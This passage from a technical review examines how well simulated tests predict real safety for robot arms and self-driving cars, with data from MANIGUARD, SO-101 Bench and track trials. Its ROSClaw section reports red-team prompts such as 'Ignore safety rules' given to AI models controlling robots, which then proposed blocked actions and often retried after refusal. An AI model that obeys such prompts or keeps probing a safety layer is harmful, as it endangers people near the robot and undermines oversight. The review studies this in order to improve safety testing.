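3. If it did, they replaced that person's recorded movement with a model of how people brake or swerve to avoid a collision.

The last step prevents some false alarms. In one example, the automated car slows for a pedestrian on the pavement, but the operator sees that the pedestrian will not cross and drives on at the original speed, so the driver behind never has to brake. If the simulation lets the automated car slow down while the car behind follows its recorded path, the two collide, although a real driver would probably have braked.

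Across about 6.1 million miles, mostly from 2019, Schwall and colleagues counted 18 actual contacts and 29 simulated ones. The operators may have prevented more contacts than occurred, and a log of what the cars did would have left out all 29. The simulated count depends on the model of human reactions, which gave a single response to each situation even though real drivers vary. Schwall and colleagues describe such simulations as informative but not definitive. The simulations covered only a few seconds after each takeover, so errors had less time to build up than in a rescored half-hour drive.

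### How strict rules can hide an unsafe policy

The operators in those test drives made the automated system look safer than it was by itself. A safety filter can do the same for a robot arm. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested policies on a real arm in *Intervention-Robust VLA*. The arm had to put a sponge into a basket or close a drawer, and an obstacle always blocked the direct path. The filter located the obstacle with a camera and changed the arm's movement to avoid it.

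They trained one type of policy on three sets of demonstrations: ordinary ones, ones that took varied paths without an obstacle in the way, and ones that steered around an obstacle. The results for the sponge task, with 20 runs per condition, were:

| Demonstrations | No collision with filter | No collision without filter | Task completed with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 0% | 5% |
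| Varied paths | 100% | 80% | 65% |
| Around an obstacle | 100% | 65% | 75% |

With the filter on, none of the three policies collided with an obstacle. Without it, one policy hit the obstacle in every run. When the obstacles differed from those in training, the other two also did worse without the filter, avoiding a collision in only 50% and 35% of runs.

The difference matters whenever the filter fails. Suppose the camera misses the obstacle in one run out of 50. The policy trained on ordinary demonstrations would then collide in about 2% of runs, and the one trained on varied paths in about 0.4%. A test of 20 runs would probably not reveal either problem, since even the worse policy has a 67% chance of completing them all without a collision.

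Task success is an unreliable warning sign. In Huang and colleagues' tests of policies trained on ordinary demonstrations, the filter lowered task success in three of four combinations of policy and task, most sharply from 45% to 5%. A tester might have noticed from these drops that something was wrong, although a robot that gets stuck also avoids collisions. But in Römer and colleagues' tests, the filter hardly changed task success, even though the policies broke the limits in every run without it.

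A person standing next to the robot cares only about what it does, so the filtered result is the one that counts as long as the same filter runs, works and has the sensors it needs. Some policies depend on the filter by design. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) describes policies that train together with a filter, learn to avoid unnecessary corrections and keep the same filter at deployment. The safety record of such a policy applies only to the policy and filter together, so a developer who moves the policy to another profile with another filter has to test it again.

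A developer needs a log of both the requested action and the executed one to measure how much the filter affects the robot's behavior. The developer can then calculate the share of runs in which the policy requested an action that breaks a limit and the share in which the robot executed one. The log should also mark modified actions, which don't count as blocked proposals. Running the filter without letting it intervene can provide the same information in simulation or with a dummy. This arrangement, which *Detecting Is Not Choosing* used for some of its comparison runs, keeps everything the same except the intervention.

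The actions a policy requests under a filter still do not show exactly what the robot would do without one, because after each correction the policy sees a different scene and may request something different. Only unfiltered runs, such as those by Huang and colleagues, show the uncorrected behaviour, and they are suitable only where a collision would do no harm.

### ROSClaw: blocked proposals on a real robot

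In *ROSClaw*, Cardenas, Arnett and colleagues (2026) recorded both requested and executed actions on real hardware. ROSClaw is a software layer that connects general-purpose AI models to robots running ROS 2, a widely used set of open-source robot software. The layer allows or blocks each request from the model, and when it blocks one, it returns a reason so that the model can try something else. It logs each request before deciding on it, so the log includes blocked requests.

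The main tests, published in March 2026, used a TurtleBot3 Waffle Pi, a small wheeled robot for teaching and research. The rules capped its forward speed at 1.0 m/s and its turning rate at 1.5 radians per second. They also listed the permitted functions, such as sending speed commands, setting a navigation goal and reading sensors. A request for any other function, such as changing the robot's settings, was a violation.

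Four AI models received ten prompts meant to provoke violations, including "Ignore safety rules" and "Maximum speed, no limits". With ten trials per prompt, each model went through 100 trials. A trial counted towards the blocked-proposal rate if the software blocked at least one request:

| Model | Trials with a blocked proposal | 95% interval | Blocked requests per trial | Median excess over a speed limit |
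|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 9% | 4.7–16.4% | 0.18 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14% | 8.4–22.2% | 0.32 | 28% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31% | 22.5–40.9% | 0.78 | 44% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 43% | 33.5–53.0% | 1.21 | 57% |

The robot carried out none of the blocked requests, so all four models would have looked equally obedient in a log of executed actions, although one broke the rules almost five times as often as another. In trials with at least one block, the models made between two and three blocked requests on average, so they often kept trying after the first refusal. In ordinary tasks, repeating blocked commands accounted for 31% of Llama 4 Maverick's failures and 4% of Claude Opus 4.6's.

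Chance is unlikely to explain the differences between the extremes, but the data are not enough to tell GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 apart. The intervals treat the 100 trials as independent, although they came from only ten prompts, so other prompts could produce rates outside the intervals. The models are early-2026 versions, and Cardenas and colleagues present the figures to illustrate the method, not as a lasting ranking.

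Cardenas and colleagues repeated the test on a four-legged robot and a humanoid, with 50 trials per model on each. The blocked-proposal rates were somewhat higher, ranging from 12% to 48% on the four-legged robot and from 14% to 54% on the humanoid, and the order of the models stayed the same. The researchers attribute the increase to these robots having more functions, which gives a model more ways to break the rules. The same model can therefore have a higher rate because it controls a different machine.

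The perfect interception rate is weak evidence of physical safety. The software rejects any speed command above the limit before it reaches the motors, so the result mainly confirms that the check worked as programmed. A robot can obey a speed limit and still drive into somebody. Cardenas and colleagues note that avoiding collisions requires additional safety layers.

The speed limit may have had no physical effect. ROBOTIS, the manufacturer, gives the standard Waffle Pi's maximum speed as 0.26 m/s, so the 1.0 m/s limit is nearly four times higher. A blocked request for 1.2 m/s shows that the model would request a speed above the limit, but the robot could not have driven that fast. Requests between 0.26 and 1.0 m/s passed the check even though the robot could not fulfil them. For example, two models requested 0.5 m/s in one of the ordinary tasks. According to a forum answer, *translation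 velocity of turtlebot3-Burger* (2018), the control software of a smaller TurtleBot3 reduces such requests to the robot's rated speed. The Waffle Pi's software may do the same.

The turning limit of 1.5 radians per second does restrict the robot, since ROBOTIS gives its maximum as 1.82. The published rates combine excessive speed, excessive turning and forbidden functions, so readers cannot tell how many of the blocked requests would have changed the robot's movement.

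A speed limit above the robot's top speed can also distort a comparison with simulation. If the simulator does not model the motors' maximum, the simulated robot can drive at 1.0 m/s and the real one only at 0.26 m/s, even though the rule appears to be the same. The real robot would then have shorter braking distances and gentler collisions because of its motors, but developers would wrongly attribute them to the safety rule. They can detect this by recording the measured speed alongside the requested and permitted speeds. The limit would restrict this robot's forward speed only if it were below 0.26 m/s.

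Cardenas and colleagues also tested whether telling the model the limits affects how often its proposals are blocked. They used GPT-5.2 with ROSClaw and with ROSA, another system that connects AI models to robots, and enforced the same limits in every version. With ROSA, adding the limits to the model's instructions lowered the blocked-proposal rate from 22% to 14%. With ROSClaw, which normally shows the model the limits, the rate was 9% with the limits shown and 12% with them hidden.

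Cardenas and colleagues take this to confirm that visible limits affect safety behaviour. The direction is plausible and the same in both systems, but the evidence is too weak to confirm it. With 100 trials per version, the 95% interval for the drop runs from about −3 to +19 points for ROSA and from about −6 to +11 for ROSClaw. The ROSA instructions also gained the list of permitted functions, so the numerical limits may not explain the whole drop.

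If the effect is real, a profile can change an AI model's behaviour before the software blocks anything. A developer comparing relaxed and strict rules then has to decide whether to show the model those rules, and make the same choice in simulation and on the robot.

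## Do simulated safety scores predict real ones for robot arms?

So far, simulators have been much better at predicting which robot-arm policies complete more tasks than at predicting how often a policy breaks a safety rule. Most comparisons of simulated and real arms measure only task success. *MANIGUARD* also counted rule violations in matched simulated and real runs, and the two violation rates were almost unrelated.

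### Four measures of agreement

Suppose researchers test $N$ policies both in a simulator and on a real robot. Policy $i$ has the rate $S_i$ in simulation and $R_i$ in reality, where the rate may be for task success or for rule violations. The Pearson correlation shows how closely the pairs of rates follow a straight line:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (S_i-\bar S)(R_i-\bar R)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (S_i-\bar S)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (R_i-\bar R)^2}}$$

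The Pearson correlation is 1 if the pairs of simulated and real scores lie exactly on a rising line and 0 if they have no linear relationship. The rank correlation, usually Spearman's, applies the same formula to the policies' ranks, so it does not depend on how large the differences between scores are.

The mean maximum rank violation, or MMRV, comes from SIMPLER (2024), a set of simulated copies of real robot set-ups:

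$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\max_{j}\;|R_i-R_j|\cdot\mathbf{1}\big[(S_i<S_j)\neq(R_i<R_j)\big]$$

The last factor is 1 if the simulator puts policies $i$ and $j$ in the wrong order and 0 if it doesn't. Each policy therefore contributes its largest real-world difference from any policy the simulator misranks it against. An MMRV of 0 means the simulator's whole ranking is right.

Mean bias is the average amount by which the simulated rates exceed the real ones:

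$$\text{mean bias} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (S_i - R_i)$$

A simulator that is too optimistic has a positive bias for task success and a negative one for violations.

The following invented violation rates for three policies show how far these measures can disagree:

| | Real robot | Simulator 1 | Simulator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 20% | 1% | 38% |
| Policy B | 40% | 2% | 22% |
| Policy C | 60% | 3% | 60% |
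| Pearson correlation | | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| Rank correlation | | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| MMRV | | 0 | 0.13 |
| Mean bias | | −38 points | 0 |

Simulator 1 has a perfect Pearson correlation, rank correlation and MMRV, but all its rates are wrong. For example, Policy C breaks a rule in 60% of real runs but only 3% of simulated ones. A developer could use this simulator to choose the best of the three policies, but not to decide whether any of them is safe enough.

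Simulator 2 has no mean bias because it overstates policy A's rate by 18 points and understates policy B's by the same amount. A developer who trusted it would choose B over A and get twice as many real violations. A and B each contribute 20 points to the MMRV and C contributes none, for an average of 13 points, or 0.13.

A correlation also depends on how much the tested policies differ. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (Zhang, Sha and colleagues, 2025) reports a strong correlation between simulated and real success at tasks such as packing a plush toy into a box, across several kinds of policy at several stages of training. Telling a half-trained policy from a finished one is easier than telling two finished ones apart, so the correlation may overstate how useful the simulator is for choosing between finished policies.

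### Rules that a program can check

*MANIGUARD* contains 200 simulated household tasks in six families. In Clutter, for example, the arm takes an object out of crowded tableware, and in Cabinet it opens a drawer and puts something inside. Each task has a safety rule that is separate from its goal. The rule for carrying a jar of food reads

$$\big(\text{on table}\ \mathbf{W}\ \text{closed}\big)\ \wedge\ \mathbf{G}\big(\text{upright}\wedge\neg\,\text{dropped}\big)$$

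**W** means that the jar must stay on the table until it is closed, and **G** means that it must always remain upright and never fall to the floor. Software turns the rule into a monitor, which reads the positions of all objects from the simulator and checks the rule at every time step. The robot continues after a violation, and if it then completes the task, the run counts as an unsafe success.

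The verdict depends on how the researchers defined "upright" and "dropped". In Clutter and Cabinet, an object normally stops counting as upright when it tilts more than 45°, and counts as dropped when it comes within 5 cm of the floor. A robot could bang a cup against a plate, or let it slip back onto the table, without breaking the rule, as long as the cup stayed upright.

For each task, the researchers also generated 40 demonstrations that reach the goal without a violation. They used these to fine-tune four existing policies, meaning they trained the policies further on this narrower set of tasks. Each policy turns camera images and written instructions into arm movements.

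### Safety through inaction

Three of the policies were also tested without fine-tuning. They completed at most 1.8% of the tasks, and 78–83% of their runs contained no violation. In between half and four-fifths of those violation-free runs, the arm never touched any of the relevant objects, so the figure overstates how safely the policies handled them. When the arm did touch a relevant object, the policies broke a rule in 30–54% of runs.

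*MANIGUARD* therefore splits the violation rate into two factors:

$$P(\text{violation}) = P(\text{engaged}) \times P(\text{violation} \mid \text{engaged})$$

A run counts as engaged once any part of the arm touches a relevant object. The table gives each rate before and after fine-tuning:

| Policy | Runs in which the arm engaged | Violations among engaged runs | Violations among all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
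| π0.5 | 41% → 84% | 54% → 21% | 22% → 18% |
| π0 | 56% → 96% | 30% → 25% | 17% → 24% |
| SmolVLA | 33% → 89% | 51% → 42% | 17% → 37% |

Fine-tuning made all three policies safer in the runs where they engaged. The overall violation rates of π0 and SmolVLA still rose, because these policies engaged in far more runs after fine-tuning. The overall rate, in the last column, measures how often something goes wrong, but a policy can have a low rate because it acts carefully or because it rarely acts.

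A policy that freezes can also distort a comparison between simulation and reality. If it freezes on the real robot because the camera images look unfamiliar, its real violation rate falls and the simulator seems to overstate the risk. If it freezes only in simulation, the simulator understates the risk.

### Twelve matched comparisons on a real arm

To compare simulation with hardware, the researchers ran three fine-tuned policies on a Franka arm: π0.5 and π0 from Physical Intelligence, and GR00T N1.6 from NVIDIA. They built one physical scene for Clutter and one for Cabinet, each resembling a simulated scene. They shortened the Cabinet task so that the robot only had to open the drawer and keep its path clear.

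Each policy made 30 runs with the original arrangement of each scene. It made another 30 with a changed arrangement, in which either the target object had a different appearance or the objects stood in different places. The researchers did the same in simulation, which gives twelve pairs of results. Each cell below shows the number of runs out of 30, first in simulation and then on the real arm:

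| Scene | Policy | Completed | Completed safely | Broke a rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clutter, original | π0.5 | 24 / 26 | 24 / 26 | 0 / 0 |
| | π0 | 23 / 20 | 23 / 20 | 0 / 0 |
| | GR00T | 10 / 4 | 10 / 2 | 0 / 4 |
| Clutter, changed | π0.5 | 18 / 27 | 18 / 13 | 0 / 17 |
| | π0 | 15 / 18 | 15 / 8 | 0 / 20 |
| | GR00T | 8 / 4 | 8 / 0 | 0 / 16 |
| Cabinet, original | π0.5 | 13 / 16 | 12 / 16 | 6 / 4 |
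| | π0 | 9 / 8 | 8 / 8 | 9 / 4 |
| | GR00T | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 12 / 21 |
| Cabinet, changed | π0.5 | 8 / 5 | 7 / 5 | 4 / 19 |
| | π0 | 1 / 2 | 1 / 2 | 6 / 14 |
| | GR00T | 1 / 3 | 0 / 1 | 9 / 4 |

*MANIGUARD* reports the Pearson correlations, and the mean biases follow from the counts:

| | Pearson correlation | Simulated average | Real average | Mean bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | 0.91 | 36% | 37% | −1 point |
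| Safe success | 0.88 | 35% | 28% | +7 points |
| Violations | 0.09 | 13% | 34% | −21 points |

This simulator predicts task success very well, with a high correlation and hardly any bias, but it missed almost two-thirds of the violations. In the changed Clutter scene, for example, π0.5 completed 18 of 30 simulated runs, all of them safely. On the real arm it completed 27, but broke a rule in 14 of those.

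### Which policy is safer?

*MANIGUARD* concludes that simulation predicts "which policy is safer". That conclusion refers to safe success, a score by which simulation and reality rank the three policies identically in all four scenes. For violation rates, however, the paper reports that the simulated order held in only two of six cases.

The count of six comes from comparing the policies in pairs. Three policies form three pairs in each of the four scenes, so there are twelve pairs. In both versions of Clutter, every simulated violation rate is zero, and the simulator therefore puts no policy ahead of another. That leaves the six Cabinet pairs:

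- In the original scene, the simulator ranks π0.5 as the least likely to break a rule, then π0, then GR00T. On the real arm, GR00T was indeed the worst, which confirms two of the pairs, but π0.5 and π0 tied.
- In the changed scene, the simulator gives the same order. On the real arm the order was exactly reversed, with 19 violations for π0.5, 14 for π0 and 4 for GR00T.

In the changed Cabinet scene, the MMRV is thus 0 for safe success and 0.44 for violations. A developer relying on the simulated scores would correctly choose π0.5 to finish the most work without an accident, but would also choose it to knock over the fewest things, when it was the worst of the three policies on that measure in the real runs. GR00T's low violation count doesn't show that it handles objects carefully, because 25 of its 30 real runs ended with neither a completed task nor a violation, and some of these may have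 been idle.

Simulated safe success also mostly measures task success, because 127 of the 131 completed runs in the twelve simulated cells were safe. The correlation between simulated task success and real safe success, recalculated from the counts, is 0.89. This is slightly higher than the correlation for simulated safe success, so the simulator's safety monitor did not improve the prediction here. Simulated and real safe success correlate highly mainly because more capable policies complete more tasks in both settings.

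### Why the violation rates did not match

Chance is one possible explanation, since there are only twelve pairs. If the pairs were independent, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.09 would be roughly −0.51 to 0.63, so a moderate relationship might exist. The same calculation gives 0.62 to 0.97 for safe success, so the small sample is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

The narrow range of the simulated rates also lowers the correlation. Half of them are zero, so they cannot track differences in the real rates. The zeros are all in Clutter, but leaving Clutter out doesn't help, because the correlation across the six Cabinet pairs is only 0.02. The simulated Cabinet rates run from 13% to 40%, and with 30 runs each, chance alone would produce about two-thirds of their variance. The real Cabinet rates run from 13% to 70%, which is far more than chance would produce, so the simulator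 failed to reproduce real differences.

A more informative pattern appears when the original and changed scenes are separated:

| | Simulated violations | Real violations | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scenes | 15% | 18% | 0.79 |
| Changed scenes | 11% | 50% | −0.80 |

In the original scenes, the simulated violation rate was close to the real one. When the researchers changed an object's appearance or moved the objects, real violations almost tripled, but simulated ones fell slightly. The overall correlation of 0.09 combines a positive relationship with a negative one. This evidence is only suggestive, because each half has only six pairs, one Cabinet result accounts for much of the positive correlation, and patterns are easier to find when one looks for them after seeing the results. If the pattern holds up, the simulator failed in situations that developers have not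 yet tried on the robot, which is where they most need it.

The mismatch in the changed scenes has at least three possible causes. The physical scenes only approximately matched the simulated ones, and among crowded tableware a centimetre's difference may determine whether the gripper clips a neighbouring cup. Real friction, weight and stiffness may also make objects topple more easily than in simulation. Finally, the monitor scored the simulated runs, but a person scored the real ones by eye because the monitor needs exact positions that only a simulator can supply. A person might record a cup that slips and lands on the table as dropped, although it would not count as dropped under the simulator's rule.

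The published counts cannot separate these reasons, but further tests could. Engineers could track the real objects with cameras and run the same monitor on their positions, so that real and simulated trials were judged the same way. They could also replay the real arm's recorded movements in the simulator. If the simulated cups stayed upright during a movement that toppled the real ones, the problem would be the simulated scene or contact physics, not the policy's choice of movement.

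The simulator reproduced some kinds of accident. In both simulation and the real world, GR00T sometimes opened the drawer only after knocking over the object in front of it. A developer can use such a simulator to discover what might go wrong, even if it gives a poor estimate of how often.

### What a run of zeros can show

In the original Clutter scene, neither π0.5 nor π0 broke a rule in 30 real runs. That doesn't mean their true violation rate is zero. If the true rate is $p$ and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no violation in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. The largest rate still compatible with such a result at 95% confidence is the one for which this chance is 5%:

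$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For 30 runs this gives 9.5%, or about one violation in every ten or eleven runs. For larger numbers of runs, it is approximately $3/n$. To show that the rate is below 1%, a developer needs 299 runs without a violation.

The runs must also resemble the situations the developer wants to make a claim about. The 30 real runs repeated one arrangement of one scene, so the 9.5% applies only to that arrangement. After the researchers changed the arrangement, the same two policies broke a rule in 37 of 60 runs.

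Comparing two policies takes even more runs. In the original Cabinet scene, π0.5 broke a rule in 6 of 30 simulated runs (20%) and π0 in 9 of 30 (30%). Detecting a true difference of that size with 80% probability would take about 290 runs for each policy.

A simulator can supply thousands of runs, but this removes only one of two errors:

$$\hat p_{\text{sim}} - p_{\text{real}} = \underbrace{(\hat p_{\text{sim}} - p_{\text{sim}})}_{\text{sampling error}} + \underbrace{(p_{\text{sim}} - p_{\text{real}})}_{\text{simulator error}}$$

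Here $\hat p_{\text{sim}}$ is the rate observed in a limited number of simulated runs, and $p_{\text{sim}}$ is the rate that an unlimited number would give. Doing four times as many runs halves the typical sampling error but doesn't change the simulator error.

In *MANIGUARD*'s main simulated tests, the arm engaged with the objects in 4,013 Clutter runs and never broke a rule in them. These runs covered all seven tuned and untuned policies, 55 tasks and several kinds of change. If the runs were independent, they would put an upper limit of about 0.07% on the simulated violation rate. On the real arm, the three policies tested broke a rule in 57 of 180 Clutter runs, or 32%. Another 4,000 simulated runs would have made the simulated estimate more precise without bringing it closer to the real rate.

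### A correct ranking with optimistic rates

In *SO-101 Bench*, Hickok (2026) found a more regular pattern for task success. The SO-101 is a 3D-printed arm whose parts cost about $120–150, and Hickok built a detailed simulation of one arm and its surroundings. Five systems performed the same 45 tasks, such as placing one object between two others, in simulation and on the real arm. Four were policies fine-tuned only on simulated demonstrations. The fifth combined the AI model GPT-6.1 Sol with one of those policies, Galaxea 0.5, which did the grasping.

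| System | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol with Galaxea 0.5 | 84% | 64% | 20 points |
| Galaxea 0.5 | 67% | 53% | 13 points |
| GR00T N1.7 | 56% | 24% | 31 points |
| π0.5 | 49% | 18% | 31 points |
| MolmoAct2 | 24% | 16% | 9 points |

The systems are in the same order in both columns, so the rank correlation is 1.00 and the MMRV is 0. Five systems can be ranked in 120 ways, so a perfect match by chance is unlikely. But with only 45 runs per system, the 95% interval for the MMRV reaches 0.169, and the true order of some neighbouring systems may be reversed.

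All five models did better in simulation than on the real arm, by 21 points on average. The gap varied from 9 to 31 points, so a developer could not correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount. GR00T N1.7 had more than twice MolmoAct2's success rate in simulation, but led by only 9 points on the real arm.

Systems can rank the same in simulation and reality even when many of their individual runs have different outcomes. Of the 126 successful simulated runs, 57 failed when the same system tried the same layout on the real arm, so a simulated success was little better than a coin toss at predicting the result of that run. Only 10 runs failed in simulation but succeeded in reality. Most of the errors were therefore false confidence, as far as the term applies to task success.

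*SO-101 Bench* has no separate safety score, but a run can fail because the robot disturbs its surroundings too much, for instance by moving the bin more than half an inch. The limit was the same in simulation and reality, but the real plastic bin was much lighter than the simulated one, so it slid more easily and the limit was much harder to meet. Hickok gives this difference as the main reason for the low real success rates on the bin tasks.

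Hickok advises treating simulated success as an upper bound on real performance. All five systems here fit that pattern, but the evidence comes from one simulator. In *MANIGUARD*'s comparison, real task success was higher than simulated success in six of the twelve cells. Agreement between simulated and real results also may not carry over to new set-ups. Hickok cites a later test of SIMPLER with 1,115 real runs, in which the simulated ranking of five policies agreed only weakly with the real ranking.

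Some published correlations also compare one policy's score in simulation with a different policy's score on hardware. Xiao, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *H2RBench*, report a Pearson correlation of 0.89 and an MMRV of 0.06 for methods that teach robots from videos of people. For each method, they trained one policy with simulated robot demonstrations and tested it in simulation, then trained another with real demonstrations and tested it on hardware. The result supports using the simulator to compare training methods, but it is weaker evidence of whether a given policy will behave on hardware as it did in simulation.

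In an earlier test with separately trained policies, Hickok found a correlation of 0.86 between simulated and real scores across 15 kinds of task. However, the policy trained on real demonstrations scored 61% in reality, while its counterpart scored 45% in simulation. The two policies also had different amounts of training data, so this gap does not show that the simulator was too pessimistic.

### Learned video models as simulators

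Some researchers replace the physics engine with a video model, which has learned from recordings to predict what a camera will see next. This is attractive for soft materials such as tissue and thread, whose physics is hard to program. Zbinden, Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK*, built such a simulator for a surgical robot:

1. The model receives a real camera image of the starting position, and so does the policy.
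2. The policy chooses its next movements.
3. From the image and the movements, the model generates the next 12 frames, or 1.2 seconds of video.
4. The policy receives the last generated frame as if it came from a camera, and the cycle repeats.

People or an automatic classifier then judge from the video whether the robot succeeded. The researchers tested three kinds of policy, each half-trained and fully trained, on four tasks with a practice suture pad, such as picking up a needle and tying a knot. The 24 simulated success rates had a correlation of 0.72 with the real ones, but were 14 percentage points too high on average.

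The model tended to generate false successes. In some videos, a needle snapped into a gripper that had closed in the wrong place. An earlier version, trained only on recordings of successful attempts, had a mean bias of 33 points toward success, more than double that of the version also trained on failures. Their average MMRV, which measures ranking errors, was similar (0.15 and 0.13), so a developer who checked only the ranking would hardly have noticed the difference in bias.

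This bias suggests that generated videos may be unreliable for safety testing, although Zbinden and colleagues measured only task success. A model trained on few recordings of robots tearing tissue may generate a video in which the tissue holds. To correct that, developers would need recordings of the accidents they want to prevent, perhaps made with dummies or animal tissue. The generated videos also contain no force measurements, so they cannot show directly whether a robot stayed within a force limit. Even visible events can be hard to judge, because needles, threads and gripper tips often have blurred edges. *MANIGUARD*'s monitor can read the exact tilt of a simulated cup, but anyone scoring a generated video has to estimate the tilt from the picture.

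## Do simulated failures recur in real driving?

Some simulated failures recur in real driving. When researchers restaged simulated pedestrian encounters on a test track, the car behaved unsafely in five of eight runs of the encounters that had failed in simulation. In a later comparison using a small model car, however, none of the failures in the fully simulated tests recurred on the physical model car, and those tests missed every failure that did occur on it. Whether a failure recurs depends largely on which parts of the car and its surroundings the test simulates.

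### From a simulated car to a real one

Engineers can replace a simulated car with a real one step by step. Lambertenghi and colleagues, in their 2026 review, distinguish several kinds of test. In names such as "software-in-the-loop", the loop is the feedback between the car and its surroundings, since each steering or braking command changes what the car senses next. Four of these kinds are:

- Software-in-the-loop: the actual driving software runs, but a simulator supplies the car's motion, the sensor readings, the road and the other road users.
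- Hardware-in-the-loop: real equipment, such as the car's control computer, receives simulated inputs.
- Vehicle-in-the-loop: a real car moves, but responds to a partly or fully virtual environment.
- Mixed reality: a real car uses its own sensors, and software adds virtual objects, such as a pedestrian, to their readings.

The typical arrangement is:

| Test | Control computer | Car's motion | Sensor readings | Obstacles and people |
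|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software-in-the-loop | Ordinary computer | Simulated | Simulated | Simulated |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | Real | Simulated | Simulated | Simulated |
| Vehicle-in-the-loop | Usually real | Real | Simulated | Mostly virtual |
| Mixed reality | Usually real | Real | Real, with virtual objects added | Real and virtual |
| Track or road | Real | Real | Real | Real people or dummies |

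Readers cannot tell from a test method's name alone which parts are real. For example, *Mind the Gap!* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2021) uses "hardware-in-the-loop" for tests with a complete physical car.

### One braking test, two verdicts

A simple calculation shows why the simulated parts matter. A car travelling at speed $v$ reacts after a time $t_r$ and then brakes with a constant deceleration $a$. Its total stopping distance is

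$$d = v\,t_r + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), reacts in 0.5 seconds, and has an obstacle 40 m ahead. It covers 10 m before it starts to brake. With a deceleration of 8 m/s², it needs another 25 m and stops after 35 m, so it passes the test. With 5 m/s², it needs another 40 m, or 50 m in total. It has only 30 m left for braking, so it hits the obstacle at

$$\sqrt{20^2 - 2 \times 5 \times 30} = 10\ \text{m/s}$$

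The driving software made the same decision at the same moment in both cases, and only the assumed tyre grip changed. A deceleration of 8 m/s² requires a friction coefficient of about 0.8, plausible on dry asphalt, and 5 m/s² requires about 0.5, plausible on a wet road. The verdict changes at a deceleration of about 6.7 m/s².

Other errors can also reverse the test result. Even with the stronger brakes, the car hits the obstacle if it takes more than 0.75 seconds to react, or if it first detects the obstacle less than 35 m away. A hardware-in-the-loop test could reveal the slow reaction if the control computer causes it, but the car would still pass if the simulation used an unrealistic friction value. A vehicle-in-the-loop test could reveal the weak braking if the track is as slippery as the road. Only real sensor readings could reveal that the car detects obstacles too late.

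These errors matter little if the test is easy. At 10 m/s, the car stops within 15 m at either deceleration. Simulated and real verdicts will therefore agree more often on easy tests than on difficult ones, even with the same simulator.

### A hesitating pedestrian on a test track

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) made an early direct comparison between simulation and a full-size car. Their Lincoln MKZ ran Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. They built a detailed virtual copy of part of GoMentum Station, a test site in California, and simulated one scenario in it, in which the car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian crosses the road, hesitates and walks on.

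The researchers varied when the pedestrian set off, how far the pedestrian walked before hesitating, and how long the hesitation lasted. The car failed if its centre came within 2.5 m of the pedestrian's centre. It failed in about 2% of 1,294 simulated encounters.

They chose seven encounters for the track, where a motorised platform pulled a dummy across the road:

| Result in simulation | Closest distance in simulation | Closest distances on the track | Unsafe track runs |
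|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 2.23 m | 2.06–6.19 m | 2 of 4 |
| Failed | 1.91 m | 1.58–3.24 m | 3 of 4 |
| Passed, but close to failing cases | 4.05 m | 7.20–7.89 m | 0 of 2 |
| Passed, but close to failing cases | 4.78 m | 3.40–14.38 m | 0 of 5 |
| Passed, but close to failing cases | 5.85 m | 1.94–6.36 m | 1 of 3 |
| Passed comfortably | 5.45 m | 2.79–8.50 m | 0 of 3 |
| Passed comfortably | 5.95 m | 6.36–9.00 m | 0 of 2 |

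Encounters that had failed in simulation were unsafe in 5 of 8 track runs, including one collision with the dummy. Those that had passed, comfortably or narrowly, were safe in 14 of 15. If simulation and track results were unrelated, a match at least this good would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, treating the runs as independent. Both rates are uncertain. The results are compatible with a true unsafe rate of about 24% to 91% for encounters that failed in simulation, and a true safe rate of 68% to almost 100% for those that passed.

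The simulator was much worse at predicting distances. In one track run, the car came within 1.94 m of the dummy, compared with 5.85 m in simulation. Another encounter passed comfortably in simulation but by only 29 cm on the track. Even repeated track runs of the same encounter produced closest distances ranging from 3.40 to 14.38 m.

The distance rule was also a crude measure of danger. The closest distance was 2.06 m in the run with the collision, but 1.58 m in another run without one. The car's front bumper is 2.1 m from its centre and its sides are 0.95 m away, so the same distance from the centre can mean a collision at the front but a gap at the side.

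The 93.3% figure does not measure how many dangerous encounters the simulator missed. The simulator classed roughly 1,268 encounters as safe. If one in 15 of those were unsafe on the track, it would have missed about 85 dangerous encounters and caught about 16, out of the 26 or so that failed in simulation. The estimate of 85 is probably too high, because the one unexpected violation came from an encounter chosen for being close to failing ones. All five runs of the comfortably safe encounters passed, but five runs are too few to rule out a high failure rate. The study is therefore good evidence that a simulator can find real failures, but only weak evidence that it finds most of them.

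Some simulated failures occurred when the pedestrian set off late. These were harder to stage with the track equipment, so Fremont and colleagues chose both failing encounters from a different group of failures. Setting up the equipment took about eight people half a day, and roughly 25 runs took another half-day.

Some of the mismatch came from the staging. The platform could not start automatically, so somebody started it by hand when a countdown ended. To allow for this, Fremont and colleagues used the actual timings from four track runs to simulate each run five more times. They measured the largest deviation between the car's paths, counting a metre in position or a second in timing as one unit. The real and simulated paths differed by 5 to 11 units on average, while repeated simulations differed from one another by 1 to 4. The simulated car also turned more sharply than the real one,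 perhaps because the simulator did not correctly model the slight uphill slope. The researchers concluded that their simulator was not accurate enough to guarantee anything about the real car.

They also replayed the track recordings to look for the causes of the six unsafe runs. They attributed four to planning, because Apollo kept switching between yielding to the pedestrian and driving on. In another, Apollo wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. In the run that ended in a collision, it failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. The same planning software runs in the simulator and in the car, which may help explain why so many simulated failures recurred. Sensing faults are less likely to carry over, because the simulator replaces the sensors.

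### The same conditions on a model car

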